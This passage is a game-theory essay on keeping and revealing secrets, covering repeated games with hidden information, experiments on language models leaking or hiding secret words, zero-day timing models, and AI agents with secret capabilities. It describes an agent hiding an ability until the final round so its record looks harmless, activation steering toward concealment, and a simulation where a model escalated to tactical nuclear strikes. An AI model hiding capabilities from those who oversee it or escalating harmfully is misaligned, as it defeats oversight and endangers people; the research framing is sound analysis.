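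A program can calculate what these subjects had to guess. Gilpin and Sandholm published the first algorithm for this purpose in 2008, for the infinitely repeated game with a secret on one side. Aumann and Maschler had shown that the value is cav u(p), but they had given no general method for computing it. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the possible beliefs.
2. At each point of the grid, solve the average table to find u.
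3. Find the weights on the grid points that average to the prior and give the highest average of u.

In the partial-revelation game, a grid with a spacing of 1/4 has five points, where u is 3, 4.5, 3, 4.5 and 3. If the prior is 1/2, the third step puts half of the weight on 1/4 and half on 3/4, which gives the correct value of 4.5. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 has no point at either peak, so the best split is between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 4.2. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that a spacing of 1/C keeps the error below 1/C of the range of payoffs.

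The weights from the third step also give the informed player his opening lottery. The uninformed player can again use Blackwell's method.

The answer is always an approximation. Aumann and Maschler had found a game whose only optimal plan uses irrational probabilities, and a linear program with rational inputs cannot produce those. A more serious problem is that the grid grows very quickly with the number of states. For an error of 1% of the payoff range, the grid needs 101 points for two states, about 4.6 million for five, and more than 4 trillion for ten.

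Newer solvers handle games whose positions change as the players act. One family works on games in which one side knows everything and the other sees only signals. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends a 2023 algorithm by Horák and colleagues to games whose rules forbid some actions in some situations. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the value for each belief and narrows the gap between them until it is smaller than a chosen error, which yields a nearly optimal strategy for each side.

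Another family of games involves continuous movement, as in sport or pursuit. Searching such a game directly is impractical. If each side has 10 possible actions at each of 10 moments, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of play. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) proves that most of these can be ignored. At any moment, the informed player needs to randomise over no more actions than there are states, and the uninformed player over at most one more than that.

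The paper applies this to American football, where the attacking team knows whether it will run the ball up the middle or throw it, and the defence does not. In the computed solution, the attackers move the same way for the first half second whichever play they have chosen. The paper compares this with a reported figure of one second.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) shows that a program can compute the two sides' strategies separately, each against an opponent who makes the best possible reply. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) speeds up the computation of the informed player's strategy for a class of games with simpler equations of motion. In one game of this type, which G. Hexner solved by hand, an evader heads for a secret target while a pursuer tries to infer the target and keep the evader away from it.

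### Concealment that emerges from planning

The designers of these programs know from the start that their problem is about secrecy. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, gave a program the goal of reaching a target and found that its plan included concealment.

An attacker crosses a grid toward a target while a defender watches. After six moves, the defender places one of two barriers and the attacker continues. The defender doesn't know which of two types of map the attacker uses. A type 1 map is detailed near the start and coarse near the target, and a type 2 map is the reverse. A coarse map makes the attacker act the same way throughout a large region, so it copes badly with obstacles there. Each barrier is a serious problem for one type of attacker and a minor one for the other.

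If each type took its own best route, the defender would recognise the type and choose the more damaging barrier. The attacker loses 0.1 for each step and gains 1 for arriving, and its expected score would be −0.978. In the optimal plan, type 1 instead copies type 2's route with probability 0.358. A defender who sees that route believes the attacker is type 1 with probability 0.264. At this belief, both barriers are equally good for the defender, who chooses between them at random. The attacker's expected score rises to −0.841, an improvement of 14%.

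This splits the defender's belief in type 1 from 1/2 to either 1 or 0.264. Guan and colleagues found consistent results with other priors. When the prior for type 1 is 0.8, type 1 copies type 2 less often, with probability 0.09, and the copied route again leads to a belief of about 0.26. When the prior is 0.2, the belief is already below that level, so both types take the same route and reveal nothing.

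The program conceals the map only where this raises the score, because nothing in the attacker's goal rewards secrecy itself. It could find these cases only because its designers had built into the problem a defender who knows the attacker's strategy, updates by Bayes' rule and responds as well as possible. A program with a poor model of its opponent might conceal too much or too little.

### Language models give too much away

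Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, do not compute their moves this way, and they have to keep or reveal secrets in ordinary language. Experiments on them have so far tested parts of the problem, but not the Strasbourg games themselves.

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) uses a party game called The Chameleon. Four players see the same list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, but not which other players know it. The fourth, the chameleon, does not know the word. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote picks someone else, or if it is caught but then names the secret word. The informed players therefore have to show one another that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon.

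The players who know the secret word could win about 23% of games by giving clues unrelated to it. They would have a 1 in 4 chance of voting for the chameleon, which would then have a 15 in 16 chance of guessing the wrong word. Players who agree on a plan beforehand can do better by letting each clue rule out a fixed number of words. Karabag and colleagues prove that, with four players and 15 words, this plan wins at least a third of games.

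Six language models each played 100 games against a copy of themselves in the role of chameleon, and all of them did worse than players who ignore the secret:

| Model | Informed side wins | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon names the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% |
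| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% |

The models were good at identifying the chameleon, the player who doesn't know the secret word, but bad at hiding the word from it. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the chameleon could guess the word from the first informed player's clue alone about 85% of the time. Hiding the word is difficult for GPT-5 partly because it is also excellent at guessing, so a clue that would hide the word from a weaker opponent doesn't hide it from another copy of GPT-5.

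Telling two of the models to be as cryptic as possible barely raised their win rates, from 6% to 7% for Llama and from 11% to 13% for Qwen. When the researchers instead adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with concealment, the rates rose to 11% and 18%. With 100 games each, even those gains could be partly luck. The drop in how often a caught chameleon named Llama's secret word, from 86% to 48%, is more convincing. This suggests the model could produce more guarded clues than it normally did.

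That study had no human players for comparison. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) turned the same idea into a test with 1,394 word puzzles and included human players as well. The player sees up to 12 words, one of them secret, and writes a hint of at most five words. If the secret word is "hat", "rabbit" is a good hint because someone who knows the word will think of a magician and someone who doesn't may not. Three other language models judge how well an ally would recognise the hint and how easily an outsider could work out the word. Both measures run from 0 for chance to 100 for certainty, and the overall score favours hints that score high on the first and low on the second.

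| Who wrote the hints | Recognised by an ally | Leaked to an outsider | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

Most models matched people at informing the ally but revealed about twice as much to the outsider as people did. Gemini leaked little because its hints gave little information to either the ally or the outsider. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason before answering made its hints clearer to both. Recognition rose to 84 and leakage to 68, so its score hardly changed. Avsian and Heck published these results in March 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may have changed. But the best unaided model was fairly small, which suggests that general ability does not by itself produce this skill.

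Both games give the player a reason to reveal something. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) removed that reason. It gave seven models a secret word, asked them to write something unrelated, and had a guesser choose between the secret word and another one. All seven leaked the word into their stories. Other models with 3 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no leak, but from 12 billion upwards the guesser was right 83–84% of the time in two separate families of models, compared with 50% by chance. Short jokes revealed almost nothing, probably because they leave less room for choice.

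Models given a stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the secret word still leaked it, but in the opposite direction. One model that had to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader smashing furniture. A guesser who expected avoidance could partly work out the secret from such a story. As in the repeated games, doing the opposite of what the secret suggests still gives it away. To reveal nothing, the model would have to write the same story it would have written without the secret.

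*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for more practical secrets, such as personal details in an assistant's memory. Even when a model correctly refuses to state the secret, its harmless answers to other requests carry some information about it. The paper concludes that training and output filters are not enough, and that protection may require mathematical guarantees on how the model generates text.

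### Trouble with tossing a coin

Keeping the state out of one's moves is only half of what the no-revelation game demands. The informed player also has to be unpredictable.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this second ability in six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the simpler task, which had no opponent, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and another otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini did so every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers.

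A model that tried to carry out the 3/4 plan in this way would play the favoured row every time, which would reveal the whole secret instead of only part of it. In a long partial-revelation game against an attentive opponent, this would lower its payoff from 4.5 to 3 per round.

The models replaced one pattern with another when they were shown their earlier choices. When they had to choose the two letters equally often, five of the six switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. The totals were nearly even, but an opponent could have predicted most of the moves.

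Access to a random number generator almost completely solved the problem. The three commercial models then chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 answers, compared with an expected 166.

The models did worse when they also had to decide whether to randomise. Foster had them play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Raising the first player's prize for one of the matches should not change how often he tries for it, because his opponent will avoid that match more. Without the generator, the models tried for the largest prize at least 95% of the time, when they should have done so half the time. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, people did so 96% of the time.

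In a sample of replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the correct odds every time and then argued for a single choice anyway, so failure to randomize often did not come from ignorance of the theory. In one reply, the model wrote that it should be flipping a coin and then continued, "But since I have to pick one". When the generator was available, Haiku and Luna used it in most rounds and left an opponent no measurable advantage. The other four used it less consistently or not well enough, and an opponent who had studied their choices could have gained 4% to 14%. The commercial models were not their makers' strongest, so stronger ones may already randomize more without being prompted.

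### Opponents who miss what they see

An informed player's leaks matter only if the other side acts on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined this side of the problem in three open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. The models played a version of poker, repeated games against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy, and The Chameleon. The researchers trained simple statistical readouts to estimate, from a model's internal activations, what it had inferred about the hidden facts, and compared these estimates with what the model said when asked.

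In most cases, the model's activations contained a more accurate belief than its own answer did. These beliefs still gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and they drifted away from Bayes' rule in longer games. But the models lost more by failing to act well on the beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on them would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Putting the beliefs into the prompt did not reliably help the models play better.

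The uninformed players in Strasbourg had a milder form of the same problem. They drew sensible conclusions from their opponents' moves but did not take full advantage of them. The problem also appears in bargaining, where each side's main secret is its reservation price, the worst price it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has pairs of language models bargain when both sides, only the buyer, only the seller or neither knows the other's reservation price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, cites evidence that current models often fail to exploit a reservation price they know.

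For that reason the agents played against a program that always exploits what it learns, so the measured cost of an open disclosure is a worst case. The measure does not include what an agent gives away through its offers. A seller who drops his price quickly at first and then in smaller and smaller steps may show the buyer roughly where his limit lies without mentioning it.

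## How does hiding a capability differ from hiding a fact?

So far, the informed player's secret has been a fact about the game, namely which payoff table is the true one. Many secrets are abilities instead, such as a way into a rival's computers or a method of tracking its submarines. An ability fits into Aumann and Maschler's model only if nothing the players do can change it.

### A capability written as a state

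Suppose the informed player either has a way to break into his opponent's system (state 1) or does not (state 2). In each round he attacks or waits, and she leaves the system open or guards it. Guarding costs her 2, which counts as his gain because the game is zero-sum. A successful attack earns him 10:

| | State 1, Open | State 1, Guard | State 2, Open | State 2, Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
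| Wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model must have the same rows in both states, so a player without the capability can also choose Attack, but attacking earns him no more than waiting.

A victim usually notices a break-in, so assume that she sees her losses. The attacker can then hide the state only by waiting, which earns him nothing because she leaves the system unguarded. If he attacks in state 1, he earns 10 once. She then knows the state and guards in every later round, but still loses 2 each time. Over a long game he averages 2 per round in state 1 and nothing in state 2, so the value is 2p. He should attack immediately, as in the full-revelation game, because he earns more after exposure than by hiding.

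This result depends on the table staying the same after the attack. Suppose that after the first break-in she can spend 3 to close the hole for good. In state 1 he then earns 13 in total, however long the game lasts, so his average per round falls towards 0. His average is also 0 if he never attacks, so he can't use the long-run average to decide when or whether to attack.

### What the table leaves out

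In the games with a changing state, the state changed at random regardless of what the players did, but a capability can disappear because its owner used it. It can also lose its value before it is used, if someone else discovers the same security flaw and the target fixes it, or if rivals develop the same ability.

The uninformed player must also have thought of the capability. If she hasn't, she assigns it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise that. Kohlberg's rule also fails, as it did when she had not thought of the payoff table.

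Someone who hides a capability may not be sure how well it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly or fail because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions.

### When to use a cyber weapon

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a capability that can be lost in both ways, through use and through waiting. Its owner can exploit a weakness in a particular target's computers. Each year he learns the current stakes, s, which are what he would gain by using the capability now. He knows only the odds of future stakes. Two probabilities describe the capability:

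- Stealth, S, is the probability that it still works next year if he uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it still works next year if he does not.

Let V be the capability's value to him before he learns this year's stakes, and let w be the weight he gives to a payoff one year later, such as 0.9. Using it now is worth s + wSV, and holding it back is worth wPV. He should therefore use it when

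s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value he expects to lose by using it now. Since this expected loss is the same every year, his best policy is to use it whenever the stakes are at least some fixed threshold T.

To find V, let π be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold and G their average when they do. Then

V = π(G + wSV) + (1 − π)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = πG / (1 − wP + πw(P − S))

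In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Take P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the capability in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average when he does, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. The other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

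Using the capability lowers the expected future payoff by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08, so it is worth using on a roll of 3 but not quite on a roll of 2.

Higher persistence raises the threshold, because the owner is less likely to lose the capability while he waits. Higher stealth lowers it, and if S equals P, using the capability does not make him more likely to lose it, so he should use it every year. He should also use it every year if the stakes never change, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, since waiting can only bring him the same gain later and with less certainty. Rare but very large stakes make him more patient. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, he should wait for a stake of at least 8, which comes up half the time.

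Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and repairing any one of them might have stopped it, so its persistence was probably low. This favoured early use, as did the high stakes and the worm's stealth, which kept it undetected for 17 months.

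Axelrod and Iliev think China made the opposite mistake in 2010, when it cut off rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not repeat the threat. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the stealth, persistence and stakes after seeing what happened.

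### How long software flaws stay secret

Data on software flaws provide a better check on the two probabilities. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras. Using data from 11 million computers, Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months and averaged 312 days. If the risk of discovery were the same every day, about 31% of such attacks would last at least a year, so stealth (S) would be roughly 0.31.

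The best-known estimate of persistence comes from the RAND Corporation, which in 2017 examined more than 200 zero-days from a private research group. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give an average life of 6.9 years and a rediscovery rate of 5.7% per year. The average life implies a persistence of about 0.87 if the risk is constant. The rediscovery rate implies 0.94, but Herr and Ablon warn that this rate depends heavily on the time interval examined. Lifetimes also varied widely, with a quarter of the flaws lasting less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

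RAND could observe only when flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that an owner also needs to know whether a rival has found the same flaw and kept it secret. One seller of zero-days disputed RAND's figure, telling Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average was closer to one year, which would put persistence at about 0.37.

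More recent evidence also points to shorter lives. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that flaws in open-source packages last 847 to 1,473 days on average, depending on the software ecosystem. If the risk were constant, persistence would be 0.65 to 0.78. But these lifetimes start when a flaw enters the code rather than when somebody secretly finds it, and they cover only flaws that were eventually fixed.

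In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search twelve components of a December 2025 version of Windows for flaws. The agents made 248 findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Only 110 (44%) still worked on the version released nine months later, including just 10 of the 64 most severe. At a constant rate, this is an annual persistence of about 0.34 overall and 0.08 for the most severe flaws.

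These figures are probably too low for a well-chosen secret, because others can also find the flaws that an AI agent can find. Kim and colleagues identified 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the same components during the nine months, and the agents had found only 58 of them. Only 16 of the 70 distinct flaws that still worked were found by more than one model. A particular rival may therefore miss a flaw that somebody else finds.

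But the number of searchers is growing quickly. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted more than twice as many credited finders from January to October 2026 as in the same months of 2025, and 89,749 publicly disclosed flaws, up from 39,638. They could date the flaws in some software, and there the monthly rate of severe ones that were at least ten years old rose to between 6 and 11 times its 2025 level in the four months from July 2026. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

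The effect on the threshold can be large. The table below compares Axelrod and Iliev's example with one based on RAND's rediscovery rate and one based on all the Windows findings. In the last row, stealth falls in the same proportion as persistence, since others can also find a flaw while it is in use.

| | P | S | Use at (die pays 1 to 6) | Value | Use at (die pays 1 to 32) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
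| Example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 or more | 5.8 | 8 or more | 20.3 |
| RAND, 2017 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 4 or more | 5.7 | 16 or more | 23.3 |
| Windows, 2026 | 0.34 | 0.11 | any stakes | 3.9 | 4 or more | 12.0 |

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that as more people search for flaws, each flaw becomes less valuable to its owner, who should use it sooner. The public record doesn't yet show that owners are doing so. Lbath and colleagues found that each year from 2022 to mid-2026, 24% to 30% of the exploited flaws they tracked in a US government catalogue were listed there by the day they were disclosed, with no trend. If owners were using flaws sooner, that share might have risen.

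A flaw can also remain useful after it is exposed. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, and many organisations install the fix late. Stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense can therefore be high against a careless target even if everyone knows about the attack. They use this to help explain why Chinese cyber espionage continued despite frequent discovery.

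### When to show a capability

A secret weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Suppose a rival would gain 3 by seizing an island but lose 10 if the owner could strike back. She holds off only if she thinks the chance that he can is above 3/13, or about 23%. If she puts it at 1/10, she goes ahead, even if he has the weapon. As with the secret war plan in Fearon's example, just announcing the weapon would not help. A demonstration would convince her, but it might also show her how to build a defence.

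Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study how states handle this trade-off with clandestine capabilities. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it, these capabilities may stop working altogether once an opponent understands them. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has others that do the same job and if the opponent would find it hard to respond.

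Axelrod and Iliev's numbers can illustrate both conditions. Suppose a capability is worth 5.77 if kept secret, and revealing it gives up that value in exchange for deterrence worth 1 a year until the rival has a defence. With w = 0.9, revealing it is worthwhile only if the defence takes at least nine years to build. If the owner has a substitute and so loses only 1.5, two years are enough.

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that in the 1960s this tracking gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get otherwise. American officials also believed the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily, so they guarded the secret closely. After a spy ring in the US Navy revealed it,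 the Soviets built missiles with a much longer range, which let their submarines stay close to home, protected by other forces.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered part of the capability and talked about it much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. US officials had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

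The change was less abrupt than this suggests. The Center for Naval Analyses, in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets. But a state can announce that it intends to attack submarines without revealing how well it can find them.

Long expects states to use such capabilities in a major war and sees limited value in revealing them during a crisis, because the opponent may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks revelation is most useful in a long peacetime competition, where it can influence what the opponent decides to build. Mahnken suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that planners should also consider that a rival may waste money on defences. The equivalent in the break-in game is the 2 per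 round that the uninformed player pays for guarding.

A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details (Green and Long, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, 2017). In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

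This is a form of splitting with three states: no capability, a capability that uses method A, and one that uses method B. Suppose the rival assigns these states probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A demonstration that looks the same with either method changes the probabilities to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. She is now certain that the capability exists, but she still considers the two methods equally likely, so she is no better at guessing which defence to build.

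### Where these accounts agree with Aumann and Maschler

Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the holder of a secret weighs a gain now against a loss in every later period, as the informed player does in a repeated game. If exposure would do him no harm, he should use what he has, whether the secret is a fact or a weapon. Green and Long's second condition works the same way, because exposure does little harm when the opponent responds slowly. In their stealth aircraft example, as in the partial-revelation game, the best choice lies between full secrecy and full disclosure.

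The biggest difference is that a fact can be worth hiding for ever. In the no-revelation game, the informed player earns 2.5 per round by never using his secret, because his opponent has to allow for both states. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an unused weapon earns nothing and may stop working, so its owner hides it only until a good enough occasion to use it comes. According to Green and Long, an owner who hides a capability also gives up whatever he could gain by deterring his rival. Deterrence can benefit both sides if it prevents a war, so a zero-sum game can't fully describe the choice to hide a capability.

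Axelrod and Iliev's target also never responds to the owner's strategy, since S and P stay fixed even though they depend on its vigilance. A target that knew the owner's threshold could be more vigilant whenever the stakes were high. In the example with a value of 5.77, suppose the target can block every attack when the die shows 5 or 6. If the owner holds back in those years, the capability's value falls to 3.26, and he should use it at stakes of 2 or more. He would then want to make his timing harder to predict, and the problem would again be a game in which two players reason about each other. Axelrod and Iliev leave that game to future research.

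### One decisive use

All of these models assume that the contest continues after a player uses the capability. In the no-revelation game, the informed player can safely act on his knowledge of the state in the last round, because his opponent can no longer respond. If one attack can win the whole contest, the player who has it can safely use it in any round, because the contest ends before his opponent can respond.

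A hidden capability that can do great damage in one use removes most of the uninformed player's protection. Kohlberg's rule works because she can correct her play after a loss, so each loss must be small compared with the whole game. Renault's bound on her error is 2M/√n per round, where M measures the largest payoffs. If M is 10, the bound is 0.2 over 10,000 rounds. If she can lose 100,000 in a single attack, as much as losing 10 in every round, the bound rises to 2,000 per round, which is too large to be useful. She therefore has to defend herself before the first attack. If guarding lowers her payoff by 2 per round and would stop the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack in that round is above 1 in 50,000.

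She also can't learn much from a long period of calm. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for a better occasion. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her opponent has a decisive weapon, and ten years pass without an attack. If he would use it in one year out of six on average, her belief that he has it falls from 0.5 to 0.14. If he is waiting for an occasion that comes once in a hundred years, it falls only to 0.47.

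## What follows for AI agents that hold secret capabilities?

Suppose a company's AI agent competes with the same rival every day and has found a way through one of the rival's two defences. It could use the method at once, save it for later, or carry on as if it had found nothing. If the contest fits Aumann and Maschler's model, we can work out which plan earns the most.

The totals are calculated from results already proved. Interpreting the payoff tables as contests between AI agents is an inference. The judgements about who gains when an assumption fails are also inferences, except where a named work supports them.

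### One hundred rounds

The no-revelation game with a prior of 1/2 can model an agent trying to get through a rival's two defences, A and B. The agent can get through only A in state 1 and only B in state 2. Each round, the agent tries A (Top) or B (Bottom), and the rival can strengthen only one defence, either B (Left) or A (Right). The agent gains 10 if it tries the defence it can get through and the rival has strengthened the other one. The rival sees which defence the agent tried but not whether it got through, as might happen if the agent copies data without leaving a trace.

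| Plan | Expected total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Use the ability from the start | 5 |
| Choose at random in every round | 250 |
| Choose at random for 99 rounds, then use the ability | 252.5 |
| Upper limit for any plan | 255.7 |

An agent would also earn 250 if it could defeat one defence but had no idea which one. Knowing which defence it can defeat therefore adds at most 5.7, or about 2%.

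The private knowledge is nearly worthless for 99 rounds, but the ability itself is worth far more. An agent that could defeat neither defence would earn nothing, while an agent with the ability profits even without that knowledge, because the rival has to leave one defence weak in every round.

### Why the last round is dangerous

While the agent hides what it knows, it gets through in one round out of four. In the last round, it gets through half the time. Even if the rival knows that the agent will use the ability then, it doesn't know which defence to strengthen. The rival could pay to strengthen both, which would save it 5 in the last round but only 2.5 in any other.

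The rival can't detect the danger from the record of play either, because for 99 rounds an agent that is waiting for the end behaves exactly like one that doesn't know its own strength. If the rival estimates the danger from its past losses, its estimate will be half the true figure.

The knowledge is worth more when the stakes rise at the end. If the last round counts a hundred times as much as each of the others, an agent that waits until then to use its knowledge earns 747.5 in total and an agent without the knowledge earns 497.5, a difference of 250 instead of 2.5.

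All this depends on the agent knowing when the contest will end. If the contest instead stops after each round with probability 1/100, it still lasts 100 rounds on average, but the agent can't save its secret for the last round. It can only make small disclosures along the way, which add at most 0.63 to its expected 250, by the same reasoning as for a fixed length. A rival can therefore remove most of the secret's value by keeping the end date open, for example with a contract that either side may end at any time. This works only if the agent is also unsure of the date. If the agent can choose when to end the contest, it gets its last-round gain regardless of the contract.

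Some evidence suggests that deadlines change how AI models behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last, chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. A rule that simulates accidents turned this into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just noted the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions, and had predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini warned that repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but predicted only a threat.

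Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2's opponent also knew about the weapon but misjudged GPT-5.2's willingness to use it. The games support the narrower point that a long record of restraint is poor evidence of what a player will do on the final turn.

### Does better modelling beat better concealment?

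AI may make agents better both at hiding secrets and at detecting each other's. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists hiding versus finding as one of the four. When an agent's own moves are the only evidence of its secret, the theorem suggests that neither improvement gives a lasting advantage.

In the no-revelation game, each side can secure the long-run value of 2.5 without any model of the other, the agent by tossing a coin and the rival by following Kohlberg's rule. Skill makes a large difference only while one side lacks it, as these long-run payoffs per round show:

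| | Rival reads the moves perfectly | Rival ignores the moves and tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the state | 0 | 5 |
| Agent hides the state | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Once the agent hides well, the rival gains nothing by modelling the agent better, and how much the rival eventually learns depends on the payoffs. If both play optimally from a prior of 1/2, the rival can name the state correctly half the time in the no-revelation game, three quarters of the time in the partial-revelation game and always in the full-revelation game. More computing power on either side would not change those figures. Where u is concave, the rival stays uncertain because keeping it uncertain is the agent's best plan. In the game that Guan and colleagues solved, the defender knew the attacker's entire strategy and saw the copied route, but still couldn't be sure which map the attacker had.

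A sufficiently intelligent observer will work out what an agent is hiding if the agent's choices follow habits. This applies to today's language models, which leak secrets in their wording and randomise badly without a random number generator. But if an agent draws its move properly at random, ignoring the state, the move contains no information about the state. Keeping a secret out of every action is harder than withholding it in conversation. In *Trilemma* (2026), stricter confidentiality instructions cut the share of AI agents that disclosed personal information from 71% to 29% and then to 1%, but these figures don't measure whether the information affected the agents' other actions.

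Agents may also learn to conceal what they know later than they learn to infer what is hidden from them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that gathering information is useful even to an agent on its own, while concealing one's type has value only if someone else can respond. An agent trained alone therefore has a reason to learn to infer hidden facts, but no reason to learn to conceal its type. If concealment does develop later, rivals may do well against the first agents that hold secrets and worse against agents trained with opponents.

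The argument fails in two kinds of contest. In the first, the rival has evidence other than moves, such as stolen files, sensor readings or tests on a copy of the same model. Suppose both sides see a tip about the state that is right 80% of the time. The rival's belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent's long-run payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.6. No theorem limits how much such evidence can reveal, and rivals will look for it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies AI agents whose opponents probe for information to use against the person the agent represents. Fixed privacy filters don't capture this threat. Finding a submarine also depends on sensors, so the theorem can't predict who will win that competition.

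The second exception is a game without a value. This can arise when both agents hold secrets, as two competing AI developers presumably do, or when the score is not the average payoff, as in the example by Castellon Koltun and colleagues. In such games the payoff depends on who can work out the other's plan, so modelling the opponent better helps even when neither player makes mistakes. We can rely on the claim that the shape of u fixes the outcome only when just one agent holds a secret and the score is the average payoff.

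### Which way each failed assumption pushes

The long-run theorems were written for diplomats, but in one respect they suit AI agents better, because agents can play rounds much faster. Two delegations that meet weekly would need 192 years to complete 10,000 rounds, while two programs that meet once a second need less than three hours. But an agent may care only about its current task, even if its owner will deal with the same rival for years. If the agent gives the current round more than half of the total weight, it does better by using the secret at once than by hiding it throughout. Short-sighted agents will therefore reveal their owners' secrets early, which benefits the rival.

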